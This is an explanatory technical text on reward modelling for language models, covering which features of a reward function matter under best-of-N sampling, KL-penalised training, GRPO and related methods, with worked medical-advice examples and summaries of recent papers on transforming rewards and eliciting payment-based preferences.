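The success of agreement doesn't quite show that the method learned strength of preference. Four people will all quickly choose £10 over £9, even though the difference is only £1. Agreement and speed both measure how clear a choice is, so they have the same weakness as choice frequencies. Emphasising clear cases may still help a reward function predict which response people prefer, which is what the benchmark measures. Decisions under risk also depend on how strong those preferences are, and developers might do better to ask people what they would give up for each improvement.

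### Separating goals from mistakes

All these methods start from an assumption about how people make mistakes. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that we can't get this assumption from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, and many combinations lead to the same behaviour. Suppose we know what the patient would do in every possible situation. Her behaviour fits at least three accounts:

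- She plans perfectly, and her reward function gives the highest rewards to whatever she in fact does.
- She always does what is worst by her own standards, and her reward function is the negative of the one above.
- She has no goals, so every reward is zero, and her planner produces the same behaviour whatever the rewards are.

Armstrong and Mindermann also proved that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out these accounts, even though they are contrived. Each of the three takes hardly any longer to describe than the behaviour itself. A realistic account of a person's goals and biases contains information that the behaviour lacks, so it may well be more complicated.

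The same reversal is possible in the Bradley–Terry model, because replacing u with −u and β with −β leaves every choice probability the same. Developers rule this out by assuming that β is positive, which means that people choose what they prefer more often than not. Nobody seriously doubts this in general, but we can't establish it from the comparisons.

Science can succeed even though evidence never completely determines a theory, because rival theories usually either make different predictions or lead to the same practical advice. The accounts of the patient make the same predictions about everything she will ever do, but they imply different ways of helping her. The program should respect her refusal of the operation if she plans perfectly, but overrule it if she always does what is worst for her.

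Another reply is that a few modest assumptions are enough. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the biases of simulated people, either by using tasks in which they already knew the person's goal or by assuming that the person was close to perfect. This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, which shows only that some assumption has to come from outside the person's behavior. People seem to understand one another's goals fairly well, probably because they share many assumptions about what counts as a mistake.

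Such assumptions exclude the absurd accounts more easily than the plausible ones. If the patient weights probabilities, for example, her choices between gambles can't show whether the weighting is an error or a reasonable concern about risk. Her doctor could explain the effect and ask whether she wants to correct it. But her answer would be more behaviour, and we could use it only by assuming that her considered judgement about her choices is better evidence of her goals than the choices themselves.

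## What an AI system needs to match, and when the order is enough

Human feedback leaves some of the numbers in a reward function undetermined, but this matters only if a system's behaviour depends on those numbers. Some uses of a reward function need only the order of the options, while others need the gaps between their rewards, or even the unit.

### Choosing the best option

Suppose a patient gives a care program a *prompt* (a question or instruction) about her painkillers. The language model behind the program gives a vague answer 50% of the time, a correct answer 30%, and a correct answer with a warning about the maximum dose 20%. She likes the answer with the warning best and the vague one least.

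If the program could compare all three answers and pick one, it would need only her ranking. The ranking is also enough for *best-of-N sampling*, in which the model writes N answers and the program keeps the one with the highest reward. With N = 4, the patient gets the vague answer only if all four are vague, which has a probability of 0.5⁴, or 6%. She gets the warning if at least one answer contains it, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. These figures are the same whether the three rewards are 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 1,000.

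A ranking of the available options is enough for choosing the best one. But when the options are lotteries, such as the operation, a ranking of their *outcomes* may not be enough. If a program maximises expected reward over any lotteries that may come up, its rewards for outcomes have to be right up to a positive affine transformation.

### Training with a KL penalty

Developers usually train a language model to get high rewards while limiting how far it moves from the model they started with. Let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of giving response y to some prompt, and π(y) the trained model's. With a KL penalty of strength λ, training maximises

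Σ π(y)r(y) − λ Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)].

The best policy is

π\*(y) = π₀(y)e^(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

λ log Z − λ Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π\*(y)].

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is zero if the two are the same and positive otherwise. So π\* is the best choice.

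The table shows what this formula implies for the three answers about painkillers, with λ = 1.

| Rewards | Vague | Correct | Correct with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0, 1, 2 | 18% | 29% | 53% |
| 10, 11, 12 | 18% | 29% | 53% |
| 0, 2, 4 | 4% | 16% | 80% |
| 0, 1, 4 | 4% | 7% | 89% |
| 0, 0.01, 0.02 | 50% | 30% | 20% |

Adding 10 to every reward has no effect, because it multiplies every term by the same factor, which Z cancels. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Doubling the rewards is also a positive affine transformation, but it changes the model's behaviour, and dividing them by 100 leaves the model almost untrained. Doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving λ, so the size of the rewards matters only relative to the penalty.

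Developers often try several values of λ and keep the one that works best. This corrects an error in the overall unit, but not rewards that are too large on some prompts and too small on others, because all the prompts share one λ.

### Normalising rewards within a group

*Group Relative Policy Optimisation* (GRPO), the method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, is designed to remove the unit of reward. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Developers can therefore apply a different positive affine transformation to each prompt's rewards without changing the scores. For example, rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 5 give the same scores as 0, 0.01,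 0.02 and 0.05.

*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) derives the policies that GRPO training settles on, ignoring clipping, which limits the size of each step. In a group of two, the better response always scores 1 and the worse one −1, so only the order matters. In very large groups, dividing by the standard deviation σ of the rewards has the same effect as changing the penalty from λ to λσ. As the model comes to favour one response, σ shrinks and the penalty gets weaker.

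Their formulas give the following results for a prompt with two possible responses, which are equally likely at first. The penalty strength is 0.04, the default in a widely used training library from Hugging Face. Each figure is the trained model's probability of giving the better response.

| Difference in reward | Ordinary KL penalty | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
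| 0.01 | 56% | 98% | 99.96% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 98% | 99.96% |
| 1 | Almost 100% | 98% | 99.96% |

With the ordinary penalty, a small improvement in wording has a small effect and the correction of a dangerous dose has a large one. GRPO pushes equally hard for both. (Its penalty also has a slightly different form. Vojnovic and Yun show that it behaves like a KL divergence with the two models swapped, and doubt that this was intended.)

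Dividing by σ also changes how much influence easy, medium and hard prompts have on training. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. In a group of eight with four correct answers, each wrong answer scores −1 after normalization. With seven correct answers, the one wrong answer scores −2.65. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, uses a 7–1 split like this to explain why near-unanimous groups have too much influence.

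*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the exact weight for large groups. If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, a small increase in p has weight

1/√(p(1 − p)).

This is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01 or 0.99, so an extra percentage point is worth about five times as much on a prompt the model almost always gets right as on one it gets right half the time.

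*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified biases in GRPO and proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, that subtracts the average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The size of the differences between rewards then matters again, as it does in ordinary training. Vojnovic and Yun find that combining this change with the usual KL penalty gives much the same policy as RLHF. For right-or-wrong tasks, the change gives every prompt equal weight, which is simple but may not reflect how much each prompt matters to users.

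Adding up several reward functions, say for accuracy and politeness, raises the problem of units again. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that the order of preference produced by GRPO or Dr. GRPO can change if developers rescale the reward functions separately. Its proposed method avoids this by holding each reward function's correlation with the final score constant. This protects developers from accidental differences in units, but also prevents them from using the units to make accuracy count for more than politeness. Scaling Anna's and Ben's utilities by variance had the same drawback.

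The table summarises how much freedom each use allows.

| Use of the rewards | Changes that make no difference |
|---|---|
| Picking the best available option | Any strictly increasing transformation |
| Best-of-N sampling | Any strictly increasing transformation, separately for each prompt |
| Maximising expected reward over lotteries | Positive affine transformations |
| Training with a KL penalty of fixed strength | A separate constant for each prompt |
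| GRPO with groups of two | Any strictly increasing transformation, separately for each prompt |
| GRPO with larger groups | Positive affine transformations, separately for each prompt |

### Choosing a transformation on purpose

If training depends on more than the order, developers could try to improve it by transforming the rewards first. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, asked which of the many transformations that keep the order is best. They began by defining a goal. Call a response "good" if a person would prefer it to some reference response, such as "I can't answer that" for a harmful request. The trained model should then produce responses as the starting model would if we kept only the good ones:

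π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × P(y is good).

(They also allow a power of this probability, to control how far the model moves.) With λ = 1, KL-penalised training gives π₀(y)e^u(y), where u is the transformed reward. The two match if u is the logarithm of the probability that y is good. Under the Bradley–Terry model, with rewards scaled so that β = 1, this means

u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r(reference)),

where σ is now the logistic function.

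Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. The raw rewards are the log-odds of winning. The odds are 99 to 1 and 999 to 1, so training on the raw rewards multiplies the second response's probability by about 10 relative to the first. With the transformed rewards, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. If the two responses instead beat the reference 0.1% and 1% of the time, the factor is about 10 with either kind of reward. The transformation therefore keeps the incentive to improve bad responses but removes most of the incentive to improve good ones further. Wang and colleagues add that a learned reward function probably can't distinguish 99% from 99.9% reliably.

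The transformation also changes how rewards add up. Suppose response A beats the reference 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while response B beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. The raw rewards add up to the same total for both responses. The transformed rewards add the logarithms of the probabilities, which amounts to multiplying them. If the two judgements are independent, A beats the reference on both qualities 81% of the time and B only 45%, so training favours A by a factor of 1.8.

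Wang and colleagues tested the method by training a small model from Google's PaLM 2 family to be helpful, harmless or both. Other language models judged the results. When they trained for both goals, the method did substantially better than using raw rewards at every penalty strength.

The formula follows from the definition of "good", not from evidence that people care less about each further improvement. If the response that wins 99.9% of the time is the only one that gives the correct maximum dose, the last improvement could matter more than all the earlier ones. A developer who chose a different definition would get a different transformation but the same ranking of responses.

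The best transformation also depends on how people will use the model. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) aims to maximise the *win rate*, how often the trained model's response beats the starting model's. It replaces each response's reward with the share of the starting model's responses that the response beats, counting ties as half. The vague answer about painkillers gets 0.25, because it ties with half of the answers and beats none. The correct answer gets 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65, and the one with the warning gets 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. Any strictly increasing transformation of the original rewards leaves these numbers the same.

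A model's win rate is the average of these numbers over its own responses, so they are the right rewards for KL-penalised training if the goal is win rate. But the gaps between them depend on how often the starting model gives each answer, not on how much better one answer is than another. If the starting model gave the vague answer 90% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time, the numbers would be 0.45, 0.925 and 0.975. The warning would then add much less to the reward than before, though it would be just as useful to the patient.

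The numbers need a further transformation if the program will use best-of-N sampling. With N = 4 and very many possible responses, a response better than a fraction u of the model's responses is 4u³ times as likely to be the final output as it is to be drawn in a single sample. This factor is 2.9 for u = 0.9 and 0.004 for u = 0.1. The program rarely outputs the worst responses, so improving them is almost pointless. Balashankar and colleagues found that the transformation e^(10u) works almost as well as the best possible one.

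Someone trying to make the model misbehave may keep asking until it gives a harmful answer. To guard against four such attempts, the transformation −e^(−10u) works well because it gives the most weight to differences among the worst responses. In tests on PaLM 2 models, such transformations raised win rates by up to 3% for helpfulness and 8% for summaries when the program kept the best response, and by up to 5% for harmlessness when it kept the worst. The judge was a larger language model, which agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time.

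*InfAlign* can get all its numbers from a ranking because winning is an ordinal goal, in which a narrow win counts as much as an overwhelming one. The calculation leaves out how much better the responses are, so it isn't enough if we care about that.

### Improvement from the order alone

A reward function that ranks responses correctly is still useful even if the spacing between its values is wrong. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a learned reward ranks all responses as the true reward does, the policy that maximizes the learned reward under a KL penalty has a higher average true reward than the starting model. This result requires that the starting model give every response some probability and that at least two responses differ in true reward.

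We can prove this by comparing pairs of responses. Let t(y) be the true reward and w(y) = e^(r(y)/λ) the factor by which training reweights y. If we draw two responses y and y′ independently from the starting model, the gain in average true reward is

(1/2Z) × the average of [w(y) − w(y′)][t(y) − t(y′)].

Whenever one response has a higher true reward, it also has a higher learned reward, so both brackets have the same sign and their product is positive. If the true rewards tie, the product is zero. The average is therefore positive.

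However, the improvement can be tiny. Suppose one prompt is about a drug dose and another is about the wording of a letter, and each has a good and a bad response that start out equally likely. The good response is better by 1 in true reward for the dose and by 0.01 for the letter, but the learned reward swaps these differences. With λ = 0.5, training raises the chance of the good response from 50% to 50.5% for the dose and to 88% for the letter. The total gain in true reward over the two prompts is 0.009. With the correct differences, it would be 0.38, more than 40 times as much. The trained model would be equally far from the starting model in both cases.

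The theorem also requires the right ranking of the model's *responses*. If the response is a recommendation to operate or not, a correct ranking of recovery, chronic pain and death isn't enough. For example, if chronic pain is scored 0.5, training would make the program more likely to recommend the 80% operation that the first patient refuses.

Nishimori and colleagues use the theorem to justify not trying to recover the spacing when feedback contains random mistakes. For example, suppose the first patient's comparisons of sure outcomes follow the Bradley–Terry model, but a faulty form reverses 10% of her answers. She appears to choose chronic pain over death 90% of the time instead of 99.988%, and recovery over chronic pain 68.5% of the time instead of 73.1%. The order is unchanged, but the log-odds are now 2.20 and 0.78, so the step from death to chronic pain appears 2.8 times as large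 as the step from chronic pain to recovery, instead of nine times. That puts chronic pain at 0.74, and a program using this number would accept the operation she refuses.

Their remedy concerns the *loss*, a measure of misfit that training minimises. Let z be the difference in reward between the chosen and rejected responses. A loss ℓ is *symmetric* if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is always the same number K. If a share ε of the answers is reversed, the expected loss is

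(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK.

For a symmetric loss, when ε is below one half, the loss with mistakes is a positive affine transformation of the loss without them, so the same reward function minimises both. The logistic loss doesn't have this property, but it can recover the exact reward differences from clean data that fit the Bradley–Terry model, whereas a symmetric loss recovers only the order.

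Nishimori and colleagues compared a symmetric loss with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a common method that trains the model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward function. When they reversed 40% of the answers in one dataset, the symmetric loss had a win rate of 60.7% and DPO had 55.5%. The symmetric loss also did better with no reversals, at 63.3% to 60.3%, so robustness to mistakes can't fully explain its advantage.

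### Trade-offs between prompts

The dose and the letter are a simple case of a general problem. A model's developers can't improve its responses to every prompt at once. When Whitfill and Slocum (2025) trained a model with DPO and tracked its loss on 100 test examples, the average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended up with a higher loss than at the start. Developers therefore have to decide which improvements matter more, and in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum prove that comparisons of responses to the same prompt don't provide enough information to do so.

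Their proof is short:

1. Take two models that differ only on two prompts. The first model is better on the dose and the second is better on the letter.
2. Take two possible developers. They agree about which responses are better to each prompt, but one cares more about the dose and prefers the first model, while the other cares more about the letter and prefers the second.
3. Both developers give exactly the same answers when they compare responses to a single prompt, so a training algorithm gets the same data from each.
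4. The algorithm must therefore choose the same model for both, and for one of them this is the wrong choice.

Neither more comparisons of the same kind nor a cleverer algorithm helps. The result is stronger than the title suggests, because the two developers also agree about all *lotteries* over responses to a single prompt. We could learn a full vNM utility for each prompt and still be unable to compare the units across prompts, just as we couldn't compare Anna's units with Ben's.

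Whitfill and Slocum then ask what would be enough. They treat a language model as a rule that assigns each prompt x a lottery over responses y. If a developer's preferences over whole models satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, there is a reward function r such that she prefers the model with the higher value of

Σ π(y|x)r(x, y),

where the sum runs over all prompts and responses. The prompts play the same part as the states in the theory of unknown probabilities, and the reward for a response can depend on the prompt. Two reward functions r and r′ represent the same preferences exactly when

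r′(x, y) = a·r(x, y) + b(x), with a above zero.

There is one scale factor a for all prompts and a separate constant b(x) for each prompt x. This is because the totals for r and r′ rank the models the same way, and mixing two models averages each total. As with vNM utilities, the total for r′ must then be a positive affine transformation of the total for r. If its slope is a, the total of r′ − a·r is the same for every model. Changing only the responses to one prompt therefore can't change this total, so r′ − a·r must equal the same constant, b(x), for every response to that prompt.

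This class of transformations is the same as for Debreu's sums, with prompts in place of goods. It is slightly wider than the class for KL-penalised training, which also fixes the scale factor a. The difference disappears if developers limit how far the model may move, as Whitfill and Slocum do in their theory, instead of penalising movement at a fixed rate. Doubling all the rewards then doesn't change which permitted model is best.

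### Asking people what they would pay

To put all prompts on one scale, Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Five labellers gave over 25,000 such judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena and from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. Whitfill and Slocum reported that naming an amount made each comparison take about 6–10% longer. One labeller valued a proper answer about data structures at 6.34 when the alternative was the error message "#NAME?". A slightly more formal explanation of "nuclear family" was worth only 0.13.

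The method fits a reward function by minimizing the squared error between its differences and the payments, then trains the model on that function. Whitfill and Slocum prove that this always selects the best permitted model if there is enough data and the payments equal the true differences. In their experiments they used CDPO, a version of DPO that trains the model directly on the payments.

The first experiment is the most informative, because it tests both methods against people's preferences between whole models. The two models in each case differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which they preferred overall. Each algorithm then chose between the models using feedback on the separate prompts. Either choice counted as correct if the labeller was indifferent. CDPO chose correctly in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where they disagreed, CDPO was right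 92% of the time and DPO 33%. The payments evidently contained information about trade-offs that the plain comparisons lacked.

In the second experiment, an existing reward function replaced people and supplied exact differences. CDPO achieved a 50% higher average reward than DPO, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. But exact differences are the ideal case for the method, and real payments are much less consistent.

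The third experiment used the real payments to train a language model with seven billion parameters:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Preferred response, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Preferred response, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Preferred response, differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Preferred response, differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
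| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged importance and sorted the differences into substance and style. CDPO didn't get more comparisons right overall, but it did better on the important ones and worse on style, as the theory predicts. The rise on Arena-Hard is only about two percentage points, a relative gain of about 55%, and both models lost almost every contest. The results also depend on the strength of the penalty. In the plain comparisons, CDPO led by 15 points with a weaker penalty and had no lead with a stronger one.

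Two of the arguments against the Bradley–Terry model are weaker. Whitfill and Slocum count it as evidence against the model that payments cluster more tightly around their centre than they would under a logistic distribution. But the model describes repeated choices between the same two responses, not how differences vary from one pair to another. They also report that CDPO predicted new payments with 56% less squared error than DPO, which is unsurprising because only CDPO was trained on payments.

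### Whether payments measure the right differences

The labellers stated what they would pay, but no money changed hands. Whitfill and Slocum cite research that found little difference between real and hypothetical payments. If everyone exaggerates by the same factor, the error changes only the scale factor a. Exaggerating more for medical prompts than for others would distort the trade-offs. In a separate check, labellers agreed with each other only about 67% of the time.

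Payments also have to be proportional to importance, which requires each extra pound to be worth the same. This is reasonable for small sums but not when a response could save someone's life. Suppose a patient has £10,000 and her utility for money is its natural logarithm. She would pay £99.50 for an improvement worth 0.01 on this scale. For an improvement worth 5, which is 500 times as valuable, she would pay £9,933, only about 100 times the first payment. Her wealth limits what she can offer, so payments understate the importance of the most valuable improvements.

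For decisions under risk, the most troublesome assumption is that payments equal differences in *vNM* utility. Like the patient's exchanges of physiotherapy for home help, payments for guaranteed improvements can give a cardinal scale without determining how she ranks gambles. The cautious patient's payments could put chronic pain at 0.5 on that scale, even though her vNM utility for it is 0.9.

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the developer's utility is the sum of the rewards and the money, even when she compares lotteries. Their first experiment supports adding up payments across prompts, but it didn't test attitudes to risk. They suggest that future work could infer the numbers from choices between lotteries. This would be slower, but it would measure the utility differences that expected utility depends on.

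Whitfill and Slocum interpret the theory as describing a single developer's preferences, but the payments came from five people. They divide each person's payments by the standard deviation of those payments, which is scaling by variance again.

### Testing a match

Developers most often test a reward function by its *pairwise accuracy*, the share of comparisons in which it gives the preferred response a higher reward. Neither pairwise accuracy nor rank correlation can detect errors in the spacing between rewards. Linear correlation can, since it equals 1 only if one set of numbers is a positive affine transformation of the other, but a correlation close to 1 may not be good enough.

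The table applies these tests to two sets of learned utilities for the first patient, whose true utilities are 0 for death, 0.9 for chronic pain and 1 for recovery.

| Test | Learned 0, 0.729, 1 | Learned 0, 1.8, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Rank correlation | 1 | 1 |
| Linear correlation | 0.985 | 1 |
| Decision about the 80% operation | Wrong | Right |
| Policy under a KL penalty of fixed strength | Wrong | Wrong |

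Linear correlation can also be too strict. Suppose two prompts each have a bad and a good response, with true rewards of 0 and 1. A learned reward function gives 0 and 1 for the first prompt and 10 and 11 for the second. The correlation between the learned and true rewards over all four responses is only 0.10, but KL-penalised training would produce the same model with either, because adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the result. Developers should therefore compare differences in reward within each prompt, and check that the sizes of these differences are right across prompts.

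In Whitfill and Slocum's third experiment, DPO and CDPO differed by only half a percentage point on the plain comparisons, but by four points when larger payments counted for more. Pairwise accuracy can therefore miss an important difference between trained models, though a single pair of methods doesn't show how often this happens.

Choices between lotteries test the spacing directly. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score called the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which is based on this idea. It compares a person's ranking of several lotteries over courses of events with the reward function's ranking of the same lotteries by expected return. Without ties, the score is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 to 1.

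In the paper's driving example, a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and a crash has −50. A lottery with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. Someone who agrees with the reward function on every other comparison agrees on five of the six pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Without the lottery, the score would be a perfect 1, even though the reward function would still undervalue avoiding a crash.

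Potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number don't affect the score, as long as all the lotteries have the same distribution of starting states. Muslimani and colleagues also tested the score with 11 people who work on reinforcement learning. When they had the score, they were 41% more successful at choosing reward functions that led to good policies, and 82% preferred having it. The study was small and used a single simple task, in which an agent has to find food and water.

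The score is most useful when the lotteries are hard to rank. Almost any reward function will rank a 99% chance of recovery above chronic pain and a 5% chance below it, so even a poor match would score high on these questions. If a program puts the first patient's chronic pain at 0.74, a better test is to ask her about operations with success rates of 70% and 80%. If she refuses the 80% operation, 0.74 is too low.

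These tests also apply to the preferences of language models. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to language models' choices between pairs of outcomes. Choice frequencies determine the spacing of such utilities only if we assume a form for the errors, so it is important to check the utilities against the model's choices between lotteries. Because the model is forced to choose, its answers may also not reflect stable preferences, and a change in wording might reverse them. Even a model whose answers fit expected utility perfectly might act differently when carrying out a task, so a full test would compare its stated choices with its actions.
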